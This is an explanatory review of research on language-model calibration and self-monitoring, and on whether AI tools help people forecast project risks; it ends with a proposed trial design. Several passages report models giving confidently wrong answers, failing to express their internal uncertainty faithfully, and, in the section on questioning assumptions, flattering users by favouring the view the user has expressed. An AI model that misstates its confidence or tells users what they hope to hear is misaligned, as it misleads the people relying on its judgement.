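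Models may be worse at recognising their own errors in the middle of a problem than at the end. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) had four small open models state their confidence at each step of a maths problem. None detected its own errors. When Theron inserted an expression of doubt after a mistake, the models could often recover, but inserting doubt after a correct step lowered their success rate by up to 22.8 percentage points. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the models showed control but not monitoring. They had between 7 and 15 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, so the result may not apply to those.

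### Self-knowledge, or knowing what is hard?

A model could have decent resolution without any information about its own abilities, just by recognising questions that are hard for every model. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested this with 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model predicted whether it could answer a question before attempting it. For every pair of models, Moran and Whiting then took the questions where the two predictions differed and checked whether the model that predicted success did better.

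On general-knowledge questions, the difference in confidence between two models barely predicted the difference in their success. The correlation was 0.04, and it vanished for pairs of models that were about equally accurate. The models largely agreed about which factual questions were hard. In almost every comparison, the average judgement of all the models predicted a particular model's success better than its own judgement did. For GPT-4o on maths problems, the area under the curve was 0.74 for the group's judgement and 0.63 for its own.

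Mathematics seemed to be an exception, because differences in confidence did predict differences in success there. But when asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often tried to solve it first, then reported how the attempt had gone. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, which they define as assessing an ability without using it.

That distinction matters less to the engineer. A well-founded doubt that a model reports after trying the problem is useful to her, and a warning that a question is hard for all models still helps her decide what to check. But on this evidence, if she puts the same question to two equally good chatbots, she can't assume the more confident one is more likely to be right.

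She might learn more from a model's reasoning about its chances of success than from its final judgement. Moran and Whiting wrote a simple program that counted features such as "maybe", "wait" and "guess" in the text a model generated while judging its chances. On three of the six sets of questions, the program predicted success better than the model's own judgements did, even when they averaged 20 judgements.

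### The newest models

Newer models answer more factual questions correctly, and some decline questions they would have got wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge, adds points for right answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and doesn't penalize declining. Scores run from −100 to 100. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

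Fable 5.1 also has the highest accuracy, at 68 per cent. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it answered about 22 per cent of the questions wrongly and declined about 10 per cent. When it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about two times in three rather than declining. On the same assumption, Gemini 4 Carbon was wrong on at most 14 per cent, because it can't have got more than 68 per cent right. The score mixes knowledge with self-judgement, so a model that never declined would also score 54 if it got 77 per cent right.

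AI models seldom decline to answer when they get no credit for declining. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on questions where the evidence was hard to find. The scoring gave no credit for declining, and no model did. Of 167 wrong answers, 120 came with a stated confidence of 80 or more out of 100, and only 15 with less than 50. High confidence therefore doesn't guarantee a right answer. These figures alone don't show poor resolution, though, because the models may have been even more confident in their right answers.

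*ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports more favourable results. On 200 multiple-choice questions, two models had better Brier scores than the human tester. Larger models and those that reasoned for longer were generally better calibrated, but newer ones weren't always. The comparison with humans is limited because it involved only one person, and the models may have scored better simply because they knew more of the answers.

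### Before and after a task

After doing a task, people can learn that they are worse at it than they thought. In a 2025 study, Trent Cash, Danny Oppenheimer and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested whether chatbots do the same. They asked people and four chatbots to answer trivia questions, predict American football results and Oscar winners, and identify sketches. The people and chatbots estimated beforehand how well they would do, and afterwards how well they had done.

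Both were too optimistic at first, but only the people revised their estimates towards their results. In an example that Cash gives in Bittel, in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, people who expected 18 right answers and got 15 would typically put their score at about 16 afterwards. The chatbots, if anything, became more overconfident. The most extreme case was Gemini on the sketches:

| Gemini's sketches, out of 20 | Average |
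|---|---|
| Predicted before the task | 10.0 |
| Identified correctly | 0.9 |
| Estimated after the task | 14.4 |

ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5 of the 20 sketches, about as many as people did, so Gemini's failure wasn't typical. The researchers collected the data over two years using models that are now several generations old. People don't always revise their estimates either. Those who solved law-school problems with a chatbot were just as overoptimistic afterwards.

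Some abilities have improved since. *Metacognition in LLMs* cites later work by Cash and Oppenheimer in which GPT-5 and similar models, unlike GPT-4o, could report about as well as people can how much weight they had given to different factors in a decision. The review also cites a study by Barkan and colleagues in which leading models predicted their own success better than chance, but their predictions did not improve as they gained experience of the task.

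### What users believe

Even a well-calibrated model is of little use if its answers mislead readers about how likely they are to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025) compares the confidence implied by a model's word probabilities with readers' confidence in its answers. The calibration gap is the difference between the two averages. If the model's probabilities averaged 60 per cent and readers thought its answers 80 per cent likely to be right, the gap would be 20 percentage points. The discrimination gap is how much better the model's probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones than readers' confidence does.

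Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of a language model's answers when they came with the model's ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. The researchers then changed the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, adding phrases such as "I'm not sure" where it was low. With these explanations, people's confidence was closer to the model's, and they were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

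According to *Metacognition in LLMs*, several studies have found that leading models largely fail to express their internal uncertainty faithfully in words, although telling a model in its instructions that it is good at self-monitoring improved the match. Even faithful wording won't help readers if the model's internal confidence has poor resolution.

Readers also judge an AI system's confidence by cues other than wording. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* reports that people credited AI systems with too much confidence, and that the speed of a decision and beliefs about the system's accuracy both affected this. The results of one of its experiments suggested that stating the system's overall accuracy could prevent this overestimation.

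A model can explain its errors fluently and still be a poor judge of when it is wrong. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models judged who had written a passage. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when they were wrong. The model that gave the most detailed diagnosis of its own errors was the least accurate and the most confident.

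Lee and colleagues propose that an AI system report its past resolution on that kind of task, along with its answer and its confidence. They accept that a meta-d′ of 3.2 would mean nothing to most people, so they suggest a sliding scale from "no metacognitive sensitivity" to "high", or a five-to-ten-minute demonstration contrasting a system with good resolution and one with poor resolution. They leave open whether the system should track its own resolution or a separate program should do it. A separate program seems safer because models often misjudge their own results.

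### Forecasts of one-off events

Most of these tests ask about facts, so a model is uncertain only because of gaps in what it knows or mistakes in its reasoning. Whether a bridge will come in under budget also depends on things that haven't happened yet, which changes what the three methods measure. If a model's best estimate is a 60 per cent chance of going over budget, it might answer "yes, it will overrun" ten times out of ten. The answers would agree completely, but the right confidence would still be 60 per cent. For a forecast, it makes more sense to ask the model for a probability.

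To score such a probability properly, researchers need to know the true one. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) used official US life tables to calculate the true probabilities for predictions of age at death. They gave 11 models a person's sex and current age, then asked for the person's age at death and the chance that this guess would be correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Models that reason before answering were close on average, with a stated confidence of 53.5 per cent against a true chance of 54.2 per cent. The other models were overconfident, averaging 66.5 per cent against 52.8 per cent. Across all the models, confidence was furthest off for guesses within one year, the hardest version, where it averaged 34 per cent and the true chance was 10 per cent.

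Bridge projects have no equivalent of a life table, and football games are closer to them in that respect. *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie, 2024) found that ChatGPT's forecasts of football results were well calibrated. However, ChatGPT, Bard and people all had poor resolution, meaning that their confidence did little to distinguish their correct forecasts from their wrong ones. The gamma correlations between confidence and accuracy were between 0.05 and 0.24.

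*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports the test most like an unfinished project. The researchers asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it estimated it had at least a 50 per cent chance of settling. Its average estimate was 62 per cent, but it settled 10 per cent.

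Settling even a tenth of the problems is remarkable, but the estimates were nearly useless for deciding which ones to attempt. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.351. Stating 62 per cent for every problem would have scored about 0.357, and stating 10 per cent would have scored 0.092. Some of the overconfidence may come from how the model chose the problems. If its estimates were rough, choosing problems with estimates above 50 per cent would favour those whose estimates were too high, just as choosing the bridge with the lowest cost estimate favours estimates that are too low. Someone who asks a chatbot which of ten projects is most likely to succeed will face the same problem.

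A good record on one kind of question may not carry over to another. In Cacioli's tests, the model GLM-5 scored zero on a set of questions about facts and the limits of its knowledge, but 59 points on a set about language and other people's beliefs. The engineer could not judge from either figure how far to trust the model's confidence in a construction budget.

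## Can AI tools help people judge project risks more accurately?

An AI tool could give an engineer a more accurate forecast of her bridge project's risks than she would make alone, or it could improve her own forecasting in a way that lasts when she stops using the tool. If she will always have the tool, the more accurate forecast may be all she needs. She needs to forecast well herself when a client asks her about a risk in a meeting, or when she has to decide whether to believe the tool.

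Success at one doesn't imply success at the other. Someone could copy excellent forecasts for a year and learn nothing from them.

No trial has tested whether an AI tool makes people better calibrated about the risks of their own real projects. The closest evidence comes from studies of people forecasting public events, students, and people judging pictures of blood cells. A few small studies looked at project planning but didn't measure calibration.

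### Does AI advice produce better forecasts?

AI systems have become very good at forecasting public events. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says they now equal or beat the best people on standard questions, such as who will win an election. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024.

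A more recent contest on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids that problem. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

Many of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and the AI systems are given the market's price, which already sums up what many people think. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that no system had reliably beaten the price it was given. Nobody runs a market on whether the engineer's steel will arrive late, so an AI system would have to forecast that without a price.

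*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports the main experiment on people using AI advice. In November 2023, 991 people forecast six numbers for the end of December, such as how many commercial flights would be in operation. Each person could use one of three chatbots. Two were versions of GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model. The researchers told one to forecast like a superforecaster and the other to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events happen. The control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

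| Chatbot | Average error | Average error without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, told to forecast well | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, told to forecast badly | 0.64 | 0.47 |

GPT-4-Turbo cut people's errors by 24 to 28 per cent, even when it was set up to give bad advice. The results for the badly instructed version differed clearly from those for the other version only after the researchers left out one question, about Bitcoin, with unusual results. The forecasts that the researchers got from the badly instructed version itself were 13 to 471 per cent too high, so its users can't simply have copied them. But the experiment doesn't show what did help them. It also doesn't show whether people became better at forecasting on their own, because nobody forecast again without the chatbot. People gave single numbers rather than probabilities,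 so the results concern accuracy and not calibration.

If the AI is the better forecaster, adding a person may help little or even make the forecast worse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, most of them with older and simpler AI systems. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When the AI was stronger, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations, and when the person was stronger, adding AI raised it by 0.46.

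More recent results also show only a small benefit from adding people. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) combined people's answers with a model's and got 69.3 per cent right, compared with 68.9 per cent for the model alone. The model was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9 per cent of the questions, and the model's confidence didn't indicate which ones.

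In a real project, the engineer may know more than the AI about her client and less about steel prices. She would do best to ask it about steel and trust her own judgment about the client, but people are poor at this kind of choice. Mayer and Steyvers (2025), in *A Cognitive Framework for Strategic AI Communication*, gave 198 people 40 visual puzzles of varying difficulty. Some could request help from an AI assistant that was right 80 per cent of the time, some received its advice unasked, and a control group worked alone. People followed the advice too often on easy puzzles and too rarely on hard ones.

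People with the assistant also got fewer answers right per minute than the control group, although they would have done better than that group if they had used the assistant well. The researchers had deliberately made the assistant annoying, and anyone who asked for help had to wait 12 seconds, so the lost time is weak evidence about faster tools. In a follow-up study, *Please Don't Turn Me Off* (Mayer, 2026), people who had switched the advice off were slow to switch it back on, even when it would clearly have helped.

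### Does AI make people better forecasters?

Lee, Stinar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Behaviors Mediate the Effect of AI-powered Support for Metacognitive Calibration*, tested an AI tool that trains students to predict their own learning. They randomly assigned 133 people taking a college-level computer-based course to use the tool or not. The tool improved learning gains by 8.9 per cent. Among students who had been overconfident, it improved calibration by 4.1 per cent more than in the control group. The evidence on calibration is weak because it covers only some of the students, and a difference that large would appear about one time in twenty even if the tool did nothing.

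*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) is the most direct test of what people retain after they stop using the AI. In this preregistered experiment, 300 novices judged the probability that pictures of white blood cells showed a type of cell that can indicate cancer.

1. They judged 100 cells and saw the right answer after each.
2. They judged another 100 and saw an AI model's prediction after each. The model was right about 94 per cent of the time.
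3. They judged 180 cells with no AI and no feedback.

Everyone saw predictions from the same model, but in different forms. One group saw its original probabilities, which understated the model's accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities, which were well calibrated and mostly close to 0 or 100 per cent. A third saw the model's choice without a probability.

Only the people who had seen the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their calibration error fell from about 0.063 to 0.041, so the typical gap between their stated probabilities and the true rates fell from roughly 25 percentage points to 20. At first they gave extreme probabilities but were right only about 70 per cent of the time, and the cautious display seems to have made their probabilities less extreme. The corrected display described the model more accurately but gave people no example of doubt to follow.

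Their resolution improved no more than that of the other groups, so they had learned to be less sure in general but not which cells to be less sure about. The test also took place in the same session. An engineer who saw cautious forecasts every day might become less confident too, which would help her if she were overconfident but harm her if she were already too cautious.

*Designing Against Deskilling* reports a trial in which 704 people practised fractions, most of them with a chatbot that gave full answers only on request. Between exercises, some saw a message describing how much help they had requested and what this meant for their learning. The message roughly halved their odds of requesting a full answer and raised their odds of success in a later test without AI by about half. Offering more points for using less help made no clear difference. The trial mainly measured chatbot use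 and skill at fractions, so it doesn't show that people became better at judging themselves.

*Beyond Access* (2026), a small study of one statistics course, compared the calibration of students who had guided, unrestricted or no AI help. Students with guided help were most often well calibrated, while those with unrestricted help tended to be underconfident and those without AI tended to be overconfident. The calibration results were exploratory.

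### Recording an estimate before seeing the AI's

Most proposals for a project tool combine several functions, each of which could work or fail separately. The simplest function is to make people write down their own estimate before they see the AI's.

Seeing an AI's estimate first can cause anchoring, the tendency for a judgement to move towards a number the person has just seen. Suppose an engineer would put the chance of a late permit at 30 per cent because she knows the planning officer is on leave, and the AI's estimate is 60 per cent. If she sees the AI's estimate first, she may say 55, and nobody will notice that she had a reason to disagree. If she records her own estimate first, she and her colleagues can ask why the two differ and later check which was closer.

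In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people answer each of a set of logic puzzles before seeing advice from a simulated AI. The AI was right half the time and labeled its confidence high, medium or low. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the AI's confidence was high for right answers and low for wrong ones, but by only 2 points when this pattern was reversed.

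Everyone answered before seeing the AI's advice, so the experiment can't show whether answering first helped. But answering first didn't fully protect them, because people still gave up right answers when the AI was confidently wrong. *Beyond Accuracy*, a talk abstract, also reports an experiment in which people made better decisions when the AI's confidence more clearly distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

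A project tool could also fail in more ordinary ways. If people know that the AI will give an estimate, they may enter their own first estimate without much thought. Or they may defend that first estimate because they have written it down.

### Finding comparable past projects

Reference class forecasting requires records of similar projects, which take time to find. An AI system can search reports, tender documents and council minutes for them much faster than a person can. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that AI systems may have an advantage on questions that involve looking up data and working out how often things happen.

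The search can mislead even if every project it finds is real. Suppose 100 libraries have tried home delivery, and half of the services closed within two years. Reports were published on 25 of the 50 services that survived, but on only 5 of the 50 that closed. A search of published reports would find 30 services, 25 of which survived, so the survival rate would appear to be 83 per cent when it was actually 50 per cent.

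*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes that language models overestimate success because failed experiments often go unpublished. It suggests testing this by having models predict the results of 200 to 500 finished clinical trials from the information available when each trial began. Until someone runs such a test, the library's planners would do better to search a list that includes failures, such as every grant a funding body has made for home delivery. They should also open the source for each case, since the AI may have invented it.

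Telling a model to consider base rates may not be enough to improve its forecasts. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) reports that neither an instruction to start from the base rate nor one that included a premortem clearly improved models' forecasts.

### Listing what could go wrong

In a minute, a chatbot can list thirty reasons a project might fail, including awkward ones that people may be afraid to raise. Nyqvist, Peltokorpi and Seppänen (2024), in *Can ChatGPT exceed humans in construction project risk management?*, compared GPT-4 with 16 experts from Finnish construction companies. In anonymous peer reviews, GPT-4 did better at producing comprehensive risk management plans.

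A comprehensive list of risks can still miss what is particular to a project. *How generative AI supports novice project managers in creative reasoning* (Battistella, 2026) randomly assigned engineering management students to write a project's risk register with or without AI. Independent experts found the AI-assisted registers more complete and better structured, but those written without AI showed more awareness of the context and the people involved.

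Neither study checked which risks came true, but *Cognitive Offloading in Agile Teams* (Caraeni, Shick and Lan, 2026) did. In that study, three teams at a digital agency built the same web page for a client. Claude Sonnet 4.6 planned the work for one team, and the second team did its own planning without AI. The third started from Claude's draft, then held a compulsory session to find risks the draft had missed.

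| Planning | Hours of planning | Risks listed | Reported share of risks caught | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.4 | 4 | 36.4% | 8.3% |
| Team alone | 4.5 | 11 | 78.6% | 7.1% |
| AI draft, then team | 1.8 | 13 | 86.7% | 3.8% |

The AI's plan left out every risk specific to the client's systems. One was a clash between two pieces of software, which took 7.2 hours to fix. The team that planned without AI had foreseen the clash and set aside 1.5 hours to check for it.

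The results are promising for combining the two, but each method was used by only one team, so the third team may simply have been better. The researchers also designed the third team's method after seeing the other two teams' results. The percentages are exactly 4 out of 11, 11 out of 14 and 13 out of 15, so the calculation treats every listed risk as one that came true. If some didn't, a team could raise its percentage by listing more risks. Nobody gave probabilities, so we can't tell from the study whether any team was calibrated.

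A long list can also do harm. People may assume it is complete and stop looking, or feel they have dealt with a risk once it is on the list.

### Questioning assumptions

An AI tool could ask questions about a plan and leave people to answer them. If the library's planners expect 200 readers to join, it could ask how many people in the town can't leave home, how the library will reach them, and what share of them would have to join. A planner may then notice that getting 200 readers would require nine out of ten people who can't leave home to join.

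The evidence for this is indirect. In the web-page study, the compulsory session uncovered a problem in the client's old page template that neither the AI nor the other team had listed. *How Adding Metacognitive Requirements in Support of AI Feedback in Practice Exams* (2025) reports a randomised trial of practice exams in a biology class of 1,002 students. It suggests that requiring students to reflect may matter more than giving them sophisticated feedback.

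Questioning fails if the tool agrees too readily. Chatbots tend to favour the view a user has expressed, which researchers call sycophancy. A planner who writes "we're confident that volunteers will turn up, do you see any problems?" may get a milder answer than one who writes "I doubt that volunteers will turn up". She can check for this by asking both ways in separate conversations. If the AI's probability estimate changes with the view she expresses, it is partly repeating her own opinion. She could also present the plan as somebody else's and leave out what she hopes to hear.

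The opposite failure is a tool that questions everything equally, which would lower the planners' confidence without improving their resolution.

### Scoring past forecasts

A tool could also store each forecast, look up what happened and show people their record. Only this function can reveal whether the others are working. But *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* notes that in earlier research, telling people the outcome after each judgement didn't improve their calibration, and that estimating one person's miscalibration often takes 100 or more judgements.

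A short calculation shows why it takes so many. Suppose the engineer rates each of 20 risks at 30 per cent, the risks are independent and she is perfectly calibrated. On average six will happen, but the number will vary by chance. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this variation, is:

**Standard error = √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 20) = 0.102, or about 10 percentage points**

A perfectly calibrated engineer who rates 20 independent risks at 30 per cent each could easily see anything from 2 to 10 of them happen. If she were overconfident and these risks really happened 45 per cent of the time, she would still see 10 or fewer about three times in four, so her record would usually look acceptable. With 200 independent risks, the standard error of the observed rate falls to about 3 percentage points, and a real rate of 45 per cent would almost always be noticeable.

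Project risks are rarely independent. A steel shortage could delay the beams, the railings and the opening, and all three forecasts would fail together. For the next table, we assume a modest correlation of 0.1 between any two risks in the same project, and no correlation between risks in different projects.

| Risks rated 30% | Standard error if independent | Standard error with shared causes |
|---|---|---|
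| 20 in one project | 10 points | 17 points |
| 200 in one project | 3 points | 15 points |
| 200 across 20 projects | 3 points | 4 points |

When risks share causes, 200 from one project provide only about as much information as ten independent ones. Adding more would barely help, because the standard error can't fall below about 14 points. The engineer would learn much more from ten risks in each of 20 projects, but she may need a whole career to complete that many projects. A department could pool its engineers' forecasts to learn sooner whether they are overconfident as a group, but not which engineers are.

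A tool that shows people their scores after every project could do harm. An engineer who sees that 9 of her 20 risks happened may raise all her estimates even though she was only unlucky. The tool should show each score alongside the range that chance alone could produce.

### When everyone gets the same advice

When a client averages several people's forecasts, the errors tend to cancel out, but only if people make different errors. Suppose ten engineers each forecast a cost, with a typical error of 20 per cent. If their errors are independent, the average of their forecasts will typically be off by 6.3 per cent. Now suppose all ten use the same AI, which halves their individual errors to 10 per cent but gives those errors a correlation of 0.5. The average will typically be off by 7.4 per cent, which is slightly worse than before even though each engineer's forecast is more accurate.

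It is unclear whether this happens in practice. Schoenegger and colleagues tested whether the chatbots worsened groups' combined forecasts by making people's forecasts more alike, and found no consistent evidence that they did. But they used only six questions, and the effect would depend on how closely people follow the chatbots' advice.

Different AI models may also share a bias. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that five models rated cybersecurity risks lower than professionals did. The study compared the models' ratings with people's opinions, not with actual attacks, so the models may have been right. If they were wrong, asking a second model would only have made the mistake look better supported.

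The same caution applies to simulated panels of experts. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes panels in which one language model plays five different kinds of expert. On one task, the simulated experts gave probabilities of 51 to 61 per cent, while human experts gave 30 to 39 per cent. Close agreement among the simulated experts is weak evidence that they are right, because they all come from the same model.

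Shared advice also creates a risk that people working on any single project can't see. If a city's contractors all use a tool that underestimates delays in steel deliveries, their projects will run late together and compete for the same steel.

### A trial that could settle the question

A trial would have to separate the effect of the AI from the effect of simply writing forecasts down. Suppose researchers recruited 400 project managers from different organisations and randomly assigned 100 to each of four groups:

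| Group | What the managers do |
|---|---|
| Usual practice | Give a probability for each claim, with no help |
| Form without AI | Also write down similar projects, causes of failure and assumptions, and receive their scores |
| AI forecast | Give a probability, then see the AI's and give a final one |
| AI questions | Follow the same steps as on the form, with an AI that searches, asks questions and keeps score but never gives a probability |

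Every month, an assessor who doesn't know which group each manager is in would turn each project plan into claims that can be checked against a record on a set date, such as "the council will grant the permit by 1 March". The assessor would write the claims because managers could improve their own scores by choosing easy ones. After six months, the researchers would take the tools and forms away. The managers would then forecast 20 new claims without help, and 20 more six months later.

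During the first six months, the main outcome would be the Brier score of the managers' final probabilities, which shows whether the forecasts are better. The researchers should also record the AI's probability for every claim in all four groups, but show it only to the AI forecast group. They could then see whether the managers' judgment adds anything to the AI's forecasts. In the later tests, they should report calibration and resolution separately, to show whether people have become better forecasters or only more cautious ones.

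Twenty claims are too few to judge one manager, but each group would produce 2,000 in each later test. If the claims are about as uncertain as the 30 per cent risks, and claims from the same manager have a correlation of 0.1, the trial could reliably detect a difference in overconfidence of about 7 percentage points between two groups. Detecting a difference in resolution would probably require more managers.

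Making a forecast can change the outcome, so the assessor should include many claims about things managers can't easily influence, such as council decisions. The researchers should also record costs and delays, because it is better for a manager to prevent a problem than to predict it.

If the AI forecast group did best during the first six months but no better than usual practice afterwards, the AI would have supplied better forecasts without improving anyone's judgement. If the managers who answered the AI's questions still had better calibration and resolution a year later, they would have become better forecasters. If the managers who used the form did just as well, the benefit would have come from the steps, not the AI.
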